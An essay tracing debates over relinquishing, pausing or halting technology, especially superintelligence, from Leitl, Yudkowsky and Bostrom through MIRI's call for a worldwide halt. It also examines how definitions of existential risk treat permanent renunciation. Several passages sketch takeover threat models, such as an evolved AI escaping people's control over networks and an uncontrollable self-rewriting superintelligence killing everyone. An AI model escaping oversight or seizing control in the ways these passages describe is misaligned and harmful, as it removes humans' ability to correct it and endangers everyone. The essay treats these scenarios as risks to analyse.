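When the writer Damien Broderick asked what "ready" would mean, Leitl answered on 1 May that people had to become less vulnerable first. Like Yudkowsky, he expected hardware to improve faster than software. The world would fill with powerful computers running clumsy programs. Someone might then use artificial evolution to breed an AI that exploited the unused capacity, and release it onto the network. People would lose control and might soon die as a side effect of whatever the machines were doing.

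Leitl wanted people to copy their minds into computers before this happened, so that they could keep up with the machines. But he thought AI would probably arrive before uploading unless somebody held it back. The brain has no tidy design that programmers can extract, so they would have to imitate it neuron by neuron, which would be slow and inefficient.

In September 2000, Leitl had written that relinquishment does not work, "at least not sustainably", but that speeding up some technologies while inhibiting others might save people. This is essentially differential technological development, but Leitl wanted uploads before AI, while Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI before nanotechnology. Bostrom accepted Leitl's order as a possible exception, since nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

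Leitl's answer to Yudkowsky's challenge had merit, because time spent preparing might reduce the danger if AI is likely to come before people can defend themselves. But he did not explain how to make everyone wait, and he admitted that his plan was "iffy" because the first uploads might not be willing to wait for everyone else. Leitl had thought more about how people could use a delay and Yudkowsky about what would happen if it failed, but neither had much evidence about whether a delay was likely to succeed.

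### What people have given up

In *Enough*, McKibben gave examples of societies that had rejected powerful technologies. China's Ming rulers ended their great ocean voyages in the 1430s, Japan largely gave up guns in the seventeenth century, and the Amish still decide as communities which machines to accept. These cases show that people can do without things that would make them richer or stronger. But foreign warships later forced both China and Japan to open their ports, much as one would expect from More's argument about unilateral disarmament. The Amish can safely live without modern weapons because they live in a country that has them.

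Human reproductive cloning is a better test, since every country has had to decide about it. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in the three decades since Dolly, although Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries forbid the practice. The United States has no federal ban, despite the efforts of Kass and others. Some states ban it, however, and American doctors have not openly tried it.

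But cloning was easy to give up. The Chinese team implanted dozens of embryos to get two healthy monkeys, and parents who want a baby have better methods. A country that refuses to clone people gives up no military advantage and hardly any trade. It is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from moral objections and how much from a lack of demand.

Heritable genome editing has more to offer, because it might prevent inherited diseases or raise children's abilities. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly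 allowed it. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly renewed a 2015 budget rule that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

In 2025 two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, challenged that restraint by announcing that they would work towards editing embryos to prevent disease. Preventive raised about $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The same year, three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium.

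The laws against editing embryos do not stop parents from choosing among them, and American law does not restrict the traits that parents may select for. Companies such as Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight already sell estimates of embryos' genetic risks of disease, and Nucleus and Herasight also predict intelligence. The likely gains are small, because parents can choose only among the embryos they have and the predictions are weak. Still, parents who use these services are doing a modest version of what McKibben asked people to refuse permanently.

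Biologists have also begun to give up mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. These would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites them as a possible weapon, since they could evade the immune defences that normally stop germs, and notes that leading researchers have urgently appealed for a halt. In December 2024, 38 scientists published such a warning, including some who had worked towards creating mirror cells. This is close to what Joy hoped scientists would do, but they have given up little so far, because mirror bacteria are probably many years away and chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without them.

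Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, used cases like these to argue that her colleagues in AI safety had dismissed slowing AI down without considering it properly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) listed valuable technologies that seemed to have been developed or used much more slowly than they could have been because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She noted that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

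Grace's list is good evidence that people don't always develop whatever is profitable. It is weaker evidence that they can give a technology up, because most of the technologies on it were only delayed. France, for example, gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and farmers grow genetically modified crops on a vast scale. The vaccine ban shows that regulators can hold back something valuable for decades, but also that caution can be deadly. Grace was unsure whether some weapons belonged on the list, since countries may have abandoned them because they weren't useful.

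The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has looked for such cases more systematically. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that countries have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, even when many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidates but says many need much more investigation.

### How far AI resembles these cases

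The general claim that technology cannot be stopped is false. Countries that compete fiercely in other fields have all declined to engineer their citizens' children, even without a worldwide treaty. More's remark that people had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons was also too pessimistic. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them.

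But people would lose more by giving up AI than by giving up cloning. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours a worldwide halt, yet acknowledges that no historical case matches it perfectly. Most technologies that people have restrained offered modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful to companies and armies before it becomes dangerous enough to stop. Inspectors would also have a harder job, because the computers that train a dangerous system can also do much harmless work.

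Another difference is that the ban on editing embryos could survive a violation. After He Jiankui's experiment, the authorities punished him, other scientists did not rush to copy him, and the ban remained a rule of medical ethics. If Yudkowsky was right that AI is catalytic, a ban on superintelligence that worked equally well would have failed completely, because a single violation would be enough to cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

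Whether a lone violator could build a superintelligence depends on how much computing power it takes. Yudkowsky imagined a hacker in a basement, but companies now train the most advanced systems in huge data centres full of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments could monitor these chips, largely because so few factories can make them. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons than genetic engineering, which a small laboratory can do.

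The resemblance may not last. People learn from far less data than AI systems do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. If researchers find them, a small number of chips might be enough. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) names better algorithms, the spread of hardware and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Nobody can be sure when that point will come, so Barnett recommends that governments prepare early, while doing so is still fairly cheap. He uses these trends to argue for making a halt possible, whereas Yudkowsky, who had expected the same trends, concluded that friendly developers should hurry.

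Politics might prevent even a feasible agreement. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race after the Second World War, and influential people considered giving up the American monopoly on the bomb, but the talks failed. Researchers have concluded from this that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it preserves one country's lead. An American proposal to stop AI while American companies are ahead could meet the same objection.

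The cases are also better evidence about pauses than about permanent renunciation. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, biologists agreed on rules for combining DNA from different organisms. They prohibited the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, and let others go ahead with precautions. They relaxed the rules over the following years as they learned more about the risks. The ten-year moratorium that gene-therapy organisations proposed in 2025 would also postpone the final decision.

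Grace suspected that people in AI safety often reasoned as if a delay was useless unless it could last forever. Much of the case against Joy has this flaw. Kurzweil, More and Yudkowsky gave good reasons to doubt that everyone would permanently renounce a useful technology, but those reasons are weaker against a halt of ten or twenty years. A temporary halt can end before cheaper computers make it unenforceable, and nobody has to give up the benefits for good. It would still be dangerous if only careful developers obeyed it, and some people would die waiting for treatments that AI might have found.

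## How giving up technology for good came to count as a catastrophe

Most of the arguments against Joy were about whether relinquishment could work. If it had worked, and people had given up every technology that might change human nature and then lived in peace for a very long time, McKibben would probably have been pleased. But under Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, this outcome would be a disaster in the same category as human extinction.

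### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom counted a permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential disaster alongside extinction, and whether something has caused such a loss depends on what the potential is. He gave his answer when he divided the possible disasters into four classes, whose names he adapted from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus.
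- In a crunch, human life continues but humanity can never become posthuman.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value, perhaps because beings who only work outcompete those who also play.

The last three classes all refer to posthumanity, which Bostrom defined by citing the *Transhumanist FAQ*. This brought a transhumanist judgement into the definition. By that judgement, people who stay as they are for ever have lost their potential even if none of them suffers, because what matters is their potential to become something else. Bostrom was open about this, and his paper appeared in a journal that had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

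Bostrom suggested several ways a crunch might happen. The survivors of a war might find that earlier generations had used up the coal and metals they needed to rebuild. Posthuman technology might prove too difficult. Or a "fundamentalist religious or ecological movement" might come to dominate the world and use surveillance or mind control to stay in power for good. He cited *Brave New World* as a well-known scenario of this type. Kass had used the novel to warn about where enhancement leads, but Bostrom used it to warn about a government that stops progress.

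This example combines tyranny with the end of progress, but only the end of progress makes it a crunch. Bostrom classed a ten-year Nazi-style empire as an "endurable" disaster, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

He saw that some of his other classes depended on judgements about value. He wrote that his definition of a bang assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing, since otherwise extinction would not count as a disaster. He also admitted that nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable. He added no such condition to crunches, although he could easily have written that failing to become posthuman is no disaster if people are better off not becoming posthuman, which was roughly Kass and McKibben's view.

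Near the end of the paper, Bostrom argued that people should not blame technology for existential risks, even though it causes the greatest ones. "Because of the way we have defined existential risks", he wrote, "a failure to develop technological civilization" would itself be an existential disaster, so without technology there would be no chance of avoiding one. This is true only by definition and does not show how long people would survive without advanced technology. Humans had already survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years.

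### Maxipok and the difference between a pause and a renunciation

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, for anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Under this rule, pausing the development of a technology can be a very good idea, but giving it up permanently is a failure, even though the two might look the same for the first fifty years.

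Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential disaster. A pause would reduce this to 10 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the pause never ends and humanity never becomes posthuman. The chance of an okay outcome is then 80 per cent without a pause and 85.5 per cent with one (0.95 × 0.9), so people should pause. If the chance of getting stuck were 15 per cent, the chance of an okay outcome with a pause would fall to 76.5 per cent, and people should go ahead without one.

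Giving up technology in a way that closed off every route to posthumanity would leave no chance of an okay outcome. By maxipok, that would be worse than a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 1 per cent chance of an okay outcome. Bostrom never endorsed such a gamble, and he said that maxipok was not an absolute principle. But the conclusion follows if a crunch counts as as much of a failure as extinction.

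Under the 2002 classification, giving up a technology for good was not always a crunch. People could give up superintelligence and still avoid a crunch if they became posthuman in some other way, such as through gene therapy or by uploading their minds. The ban on cloning that Kass wanted would not have been a crunch either.

Bostrom also thought that crunches were much less likely than bangs and should not dominate people's thinking. But if technological and economic development slowed substantially, he thought people would have to look at crunches more closely. A successful worldwide campaign to stop AI might be such a slowdown.

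Bostrom considered one argument against even a temporary delay: a desirable posthuman world might have to include as many as possible of the people alive now. A smooth transition eighty years later would then be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died. He left open whether to define "desirable" this way. If he had accepted the argument, a long pause would also have been an existential disaster, and its supporters could not have used his concept to defend it. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which counts only people alive today, explores a similar idea.

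### From posthumanity to potential

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced the four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Humanity stagnates permanently if it survives but never reaches "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp list the ways this could happen: civilisation might collapse and never recover, collapse repeatedly, or level off.

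The new wording left more room for people who want to stay human, because technological maturity is an ability, and a mature civilisation could have the means to become posthuman and decide not to use them. But it left less room for people who want to give up a technology. Maturity requires nearly every possible capability, so a society that permanently gave up superintelligence would probably never reach it, even if gene therapy let its members live for centuries. Bostrom had not abandoned the older ideal either. In a passage that Cremer and Kemp quote, he wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

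Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined an existential catastrophe more simply as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia "with little or no value". The definition does not mention posthumans or technological maturity. *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord did not mean "humanity" to exclude our successors. However, a reader can accept his definition without wanting any successors.

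Once the definition no longer included the ideal, anyone who thought that permanent renunciation would be a catastrophe had to explain why. Ord did so briefly when he discussed "desired" dystopias. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes these as dystopias that most of the people living in them want. One of Ord's examples was a world that completely renounces further technological progress, which he counted as a dystopia because natural disasters would eventually destroy it.

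McKibben could accept that reason, since he does not want an asteroid to kill everyone either. But it gives people very little cause to hurry. Ord estimated the existential risk from nature at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a society that faced no other dangers could expect to last about a million years, and it could reconsider its decision at any time while it lasted.

Others gave a stronger and more controversial reason, the size of what humanity would miss. Cremer and Kemp report one estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth, and another, by Bostrom, of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives if it spreads through the universe. Anyone who simply adds up happy lives will conclude that staying on Earth forfeits almost everything, however good life there is. The EA Forum entry accepts this for classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total happiness minus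 suffering. On that view, it might be a dystopia if everyone for ever enjoyed the quality of life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries.

Some definitions of existential catastrophe use expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability, instead of potential. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* defined it as the loss of most expected value. In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter wanted the term to cover an end to progress even if the result was "good lives for billions of people". Under Ord's definition, McKibben's position did not have to count as a catastrophe, but it did for readers who measured potential by adding up happy lives.

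### Is the definition loaded?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked in the field, made the fullest case that the definition is biased. In their view, the usual definitions of "existential risk" contain the ideals of a small group who combine transhumanism with total utilitarianism and the belief that the far future matters most, even though the term sounds like a neutral name for a danger to everybody. They give the example of people who live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. By Bostrom's definition, both this and a nuclear war that kills everyone next year are existential catastrophes.

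The objection is a good one. Bostrom disputed McKibben's claim that people already have enough, arguing that they could have something far better. If the future McKibben wants is a catastrophe by definition, that dispute is settled against him in advance, and a policy of "reducing existential risk" includes preventing that future. Bostrom's 2002 paper even lists an ecological movement among the possible causes of disaster, although a far more tyrannical one than McKibben's.

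Cremer and Kemp go too far when they suggest that the definition makes the two outcomes morally equivalent. It puts them in one category, just as "crime" covers both theft and murder. Only someone who also follows maxipok has to treat them alike. Their evidence that transhumanism is a niche view is also weak. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men. The survey covers only people who joined the association, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many others would agree with it.

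Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, makes a harsher accusation. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, and says its leaders turned technological optimism into a concern with safety as part of a strategy to make transhumanism respectable. But the transhumanism behind the first wave of existential risk research wasn't hidden. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe that research's worldview as "explicitly" transhumanist, and Bostrom made his aims clear in his 2002 paper.

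The later definitions may be more misleading. Cremer and Kemp point out that readers who disagree with transhumanism can easily spot it in Bostrom's wording and allow for it, whereas researchers who use a word like "potential" can bring in the same ideal without noticing. The later definitions also confuse the public. Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study what might kill people separately from the question of which futures are good.

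### Keeping options open

Bostrom's best reply, in his 2013 paper, was that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they should preserve their ability to find out and to act on what they learn. This argument does not assume that posthuman life is better. Ord similarly thought that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a long time deciding what to do with its future, a period he called the Long Reflection. On this view, the problem with permanent renunciation is that later generations could not change course if they discovered that Kass had been mistaken about ageing and death.

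To test this reply with invented figures, suppose that a good human future is worth 1, and that a posthuman future has a 50% chance of being better and a 50% chance of being worth nothing. Suppose also that people who wait will safely learn which is true.

| Choice | Expected value if the better posthuman future is worth 10 | Expected value if it is worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Renounce it for good | 1 | 1 |
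| Become posthuman now | 5 | 0.75 |
| Wait, then decide | 5.5 | 1.25 |

Waiting is best in both cases, so the reply shows that permanent renunciation is a mistake for someone who is really uncertain. But a mistake is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is drastic. Renunciation loses 82 per cent of the value of waiting in the first case and only 20 per cent in the second. To call the loss drastic, someone has to think that posthuman life might be many times better than a good human life, which is the transhumanist judgement the reply was supposed to do without. A defender can answer that a small chance of an enormous difference would be enough, but would then have to let small chances of enormous gains decide many other questions too.

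Uncertainty is also a reason not to become posthuman too soon. In the right-hand column, becoming posthuman at once is worse than renouncing it for good. People who had transformed themselves might also be unable or unwilling to go back, as McKibben feared. Yet in the 2002 classification, never becoming posthuman is always a disaster, while becoming posthuman is a disaster only if it turns out badly.

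The reply also doesn't apply to every society that stays as it is. A society could keep its laboratories and libraries, vote once a generation on whether to allow radical enhancement, and always vote no. It would keep its options open but never reach technological maturity, so under the 2013 scheme its history would count as permanent stagnation. If keeping options open is what matters, nothing would have gone wrong. McKibben's hope that people would choose restraint is most plausible in this form, because no generation can make that choice for all later ones without something like the world government that Bostrom described.

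Cremer and Kemp add that people cannot put off every question about values until the Long Reflection, because they must know what humanity's potential is before they can protect it. This is a serious problem when choosing one good future rules out another. It matters much less for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid.

### Recent revisions

Some recent AI papers use "existential risk" in a way that seems to exclude peacefully giving up a technology. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts Ord's wording but treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, which threaten widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths. A voluntary agreement to give up superintelligence would not normally threaten such harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the loss of humanity's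 potential, and counts extinction as existential on the stated assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. People who fear that AI will kill everyone can use the term in either way without first deciding whether anyone should become posthuman.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, rejects maxipok itself. Bostrom had said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. The paper argues that many may fall in between, and that people can influence which of them happens. It gives the example of a world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from engineered diseases but make the whole future more authoritarian and less diverse, and so 5 per cent worse. Under maxipok, people should create this government. But if the future without it is worth 100 provided humanity survives,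 creating it would lower the expected value from 99 to 95.

The paper recommends trying to avoid or improve "lock-in", in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely to leave. An unbreakable ban on becoming posthuman and handing control to a superintelligence would both be lock-ins. Under this approach, people would have to ask how good each resulting world would be, so McKibben's future would no longer be a disaster by definition.

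A society that gave up technology for good might still compare badly with the best possible future. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with hardly any suffering and a restored natural world, and accepts that by common sense it has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. It would be easiest to defend this utopia as good enough if there were an upper limit to how good a future can be. The paper considers that theory unpromising, partly because it would make what we should do today depend on how well people lived in ancient societies.

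One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, thought that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it might have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. By that standard, whether a permanent ban on becoming posthuman is a catastrophe depends on whether one thinks posthuman life would be more than ten times as good as ours.

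## What AI safety's founders have said about stopping AI

Bostrom's maxipok rule could justify a long halt to AI but not a permanent ban, and the founders of AI safety have mostly drawn the same distinction when writing about AI. Yudkowsky now wants governments to halt work on superintelligence everywhere, while Bostrom would prefer that developers move quickly and then pause near the end of development. Both still hope that someone will eventually build superintelligence.

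### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky's 2001 calculation was an argument against delay. His institute, MIRI, had started in 2000 with a more optimistic assumption. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI says its founders were in a hurry because they thought greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

Yudkowsky gave up that assumption. Late in 2002 he concluded that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone if they had worked at all. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, explained that he had missed this because he believed nothing could go wrong if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity. Even after he started working on Friendly AI, he did not feel that failure could really happen, much as a teenager without a seat belt does not quite believe in car crashes.

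He also reconsidered his old arguments for speed. He had given careful reasons for tolerating the risk of a basic mistake, but those reasons did not make the risk any smaller. He thought that, given how little he knew, the only rule that could have saved him was to refuse to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

Other AI researchers told Yudkowsky that if they slowed down to work on safety, a less careful project would beat them. He had once said such things himself. He now suspected that these researchers could vividly imagine losing a race but not killing six billion people.

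In the essay, Yudkowsky supports delay only as something researchers should impose on themselves. He did not ask for a law, and he still meant to build an AI once he knew how. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that anyone who insisted on solving safety first would probably not finish first, and so would have little effect on the future. Legg was right that one person's restraint protects nobody if everyone else carries on, and Yudkowsky was right that a race does not make an unsafe machine safer. Anyone who accepts both points has to look for a way to stop everybody.

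### The call for a worldwide halt

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

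He did not mean the moratorium to be permanent. He estimated that learning to build a superhuman AI that would not kill everyone could take thirty years or more, and nobody would need to learn this if people had given up the technology for good. He also wrote that in an ideal law he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology.

MIRI's January 2024 update gives two conditions for ending a halt. People would have to understand smarter-than-human AI drastically better than they do now, with good reason to be confident in that understanding, and they would need to be able to keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. In a footnote, MIRI says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. In a separate statement of its communications strategy that year, MIRI said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI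 development worldwide. Together, these texts support a ban that could be lifted, but only under very demanding conditions.

The conditions are also vague. MIRI admits that regulators might have trouble telling when it was safe to proceed. If nobody can say what evidence would be enough, officials who fear blame for a catastrophe may never decide they have enough.

MIRI still thought policy efforts such as a treaty were very unlikely to save humanity, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. It had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and after the release of ChatGPT, officials and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky now thought that going ahead with AI meant almost certain death, so by the method he had used in 2001, even a treaty that would probably fail was worth trying.

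In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title could suggest that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses the two of hiding their real aim. It quotes a 2024 MIRI document saying that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". The essay itself argues for a permanent ban, on the grounds that nobody could keep control of a machine that constantly rewrites itself and that even a controllable superintelligence would lead to posthumans replacing our species.

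The accusation of concealment is only partly fair. MIRI published its footnotes, and the book's online supplement describes how people might eventually build an aligned superintelligence. But most readers of a bestseller will not read either, and some may support a halt without knowing that its best-known advocates hope the halt will end.

Truthdig also quotes Yudkowsky saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun. He added that people do not face this choice. His position is far from that of Kass or McKibben, who would object to a superior successor even if it was happy and kind. Yudkowsky objects to present AI research because he doesn't expect the successor to be happy or kind.

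### Smarter people before smarter machines

Yudkowsky saw human intelligence enhancement as an alternative to building AI long before he called for a halt. On 9 December 2002 he wrote that he would like research organisations to pursue it. He offered to contribute ideas if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year and resolve the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration. But he thought humanity was too inattentive to support such projects, and computers kept improving in the meantime. He gave this as the reason his institute worked on AI instead.

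He and Soares now think that people should not attempt to align a superintelligence at their present level of ability. They set out their plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's supplement. It would go roughly as follows:

1. Governments shut down the development of frontier AI.
2. Scientists use biotechnology to raise some people's intelligence a step or two beyond that of Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.
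3. Many of these people work on alignment for years or decades.
4. If they succeed, they build a superintelligence whose workings they understand.

The second step is meant to guard against self-deception. Medieval alchemists could not tell real knowledge of how to make gold from an exciting theory that would never work. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's alignment researchers are in a similar position, except that their mistakes could kill everybody. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few faint clues, without a long series of failed experiments to correct him. Yudkowsky and Soares hope enhanced researchers could do this more reliably and would notice when they were fooling themselves.

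Many AI researchers would rather have an AI solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve it would already be dangerous, and that people have no way to check its solution. Modestly enhanced people would still have human brains and emotions, so their motives would be much easier to understand than an AI's.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on human intelligence amplification, uses the Reversal Test to support enhancement. It argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, then raises the question of how plausible it is that the present level is the best one.

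That first answer is not obvious, because slightly less intelligent AI researchers would take longer to build a superintelligence but would also be worse at making it safe. The effect on the risk would depend on which kind of work suffered more. During an effective halt, enhanced researchers could not use their abilities to build a superintelligence sooner, so the case for enhancement would be much stronger.

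Unless AI development stopped, nobody could count on enhanced people to choose safety research. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which considers the possible harms of enhancement, concludes that restricting enhancement to selected people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Some enhanced people might work for AI companies, and a few might design weapons, as Persson and Savulescu feared.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that an enhanced group might try to seize power. They think this problem is manageable if the members are visibly altruistic before they are enhanced, become more intelligent only slowly and work in a well-designed institution. But an embryo can't show altruism, so the first safeguard would work only for treatments given to adults.

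Critics mostly object that superintelligence may arrive before any enhanced embryos have grown up. Yudkowsky has suggested gene therapy for adults, though he thinks it unlikely to work in time. The gains from existing methods are also small compared with what he and Soares hope for. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by at most about 12 points, and choosing the best of a thousand would raise it by about 24.

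Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement cannot win a race against AI companies. They say it would not help if a breakthrough came in 2028 or 2032, so the shutdown has to come first. Governments would then have to enforce the shutdown for decades, while better algorithms reduced the number of chips a violator needed. The plan gives people something to do during a halt, but it requires a much longer halt than politicians have seriously considered.

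The two do not ask supporters of a halt to agree about enhancement. They would postpone the question of whether governments should subsidise or ban it. Someone who agreed with Kass about human nature could therefore support the same treaty as Yudkowsky.

### Bostrom's fear of never building it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb (quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*). He wrote that a sensible child would put the bomb down and find an adult, but so many children were holding triggers that one was bound to press theirs. So he did not propose a ban. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he wanted researchers to find a final goal that would truly benefit humanity and learn how to give it to the first superintelligence.

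The next year Bostrom told IBTimes UK that it would be "a great tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence, because the best possible future depended on it. He wanted somebody to solve the safety problem before anybody worked out how to build AI, and he called this an example of differential technological development. He asked for faster safety research but did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

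Bostrom also wrote in the book that enhanced people would probably help, since controlling a superintelligence calls for foresight and there may be no chance to learn by trial and error. He was more doubtful about uploading, because researchers trying to copy a whole brain might first learn just enough to build a brain-like AI that nobody knew how to control. This is a problem for people who see uploading as the safer route, including some at MIRI.

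In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom imagined inventions as balls that people draw from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from sand in a microwave oven, for example, cities would soon be destroyed. Bostrom thought stopping all invention was hardly realistic, and would be so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

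In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom was willing to consider limits on particular technologies, and very intrusive ways of enforcing them. One possibility was a system in which everybody wore a device that recorded their surroundings, so that the authorities could intervene before somebody destroyed a city. He warned that a tyrant could also use such a system, and did not recommend building it straight away. Even so, his position had changed a lot since 2002, when he mostly stressed how hard it would be to prevent a profitable technology. The paper supports conditional restrictions, and it makes permanent renunciation sound more feasible but no more desirable.

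By late 2023 Bostrom had begun to worry that people might never build advanced AI. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on his interview with the magazine *UnHerd*, reports that he thought this would be tragic and that there was now a small chance of it happening. He also regretted having focused so exclusively on the risks.

His next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), supposes that everything has gone well, so that machines can do all the work and people can change their bodies and minds as they please. Bostrom asks what would then give life meaning. McKibben's neighbour would no longer need to grow potatoes, but Bostrom thinks people could still find purpose in projects and games they set themselves, and enjoy many things for their own sake. The book explains why he wants superintelligence eventually but offers little guidance on how soon to build it.

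Bostrom sums up the advice in his 2026 paper on timing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He advises developers to move quickly until they are able to build a superintelligence, and then be ready to pause before they fully deploy it. He assumes safety research will go much faster once researchers can test the real system and use its abilities to help them. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his models, the best choice is therefore a late pause of a few months or years, and in some it is best to become able to build a superintelligence sooner than would otherwise happen.

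This advice works only if developers can stop at the critical moment. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its competitors, so it could not pause alone for long. Yudkowsky would also doubt that researchers could trust what they learned from a system that might be smarter than them.

Bostrom lists many ways an attempted pause could do harm. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to try again. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. Enforcing the pause could also push the world towards totalitarianism.

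Bostrom also fears that a pause might gradually become permanent. He compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to wait a little longer. People who are neither old nor very sick might reasonably prefer to wait a few decades. If such people always made the decision, each generation might reasonably put off superintelligence. He thinks a strict worldwide ban carries more of this risk than other kinds of pause, because it would stop development everywhere. If only the leading company paused, its pause would end when a competitor caught up.

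Much of Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky comes from their different estimates of the danger, as his own formula shows. If safety research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best wait in his simplest timing model is about eight months when the initial risk is 20 per cent, and about fifteen years when it is 95 per cent. So a person almost as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should want a long halt even on Bostrom's assumptions, which count only people alive today. But a launch after those fifteen years would still have about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who also cared about future generations could hardly accept that risk if waiting longer would reduce it.

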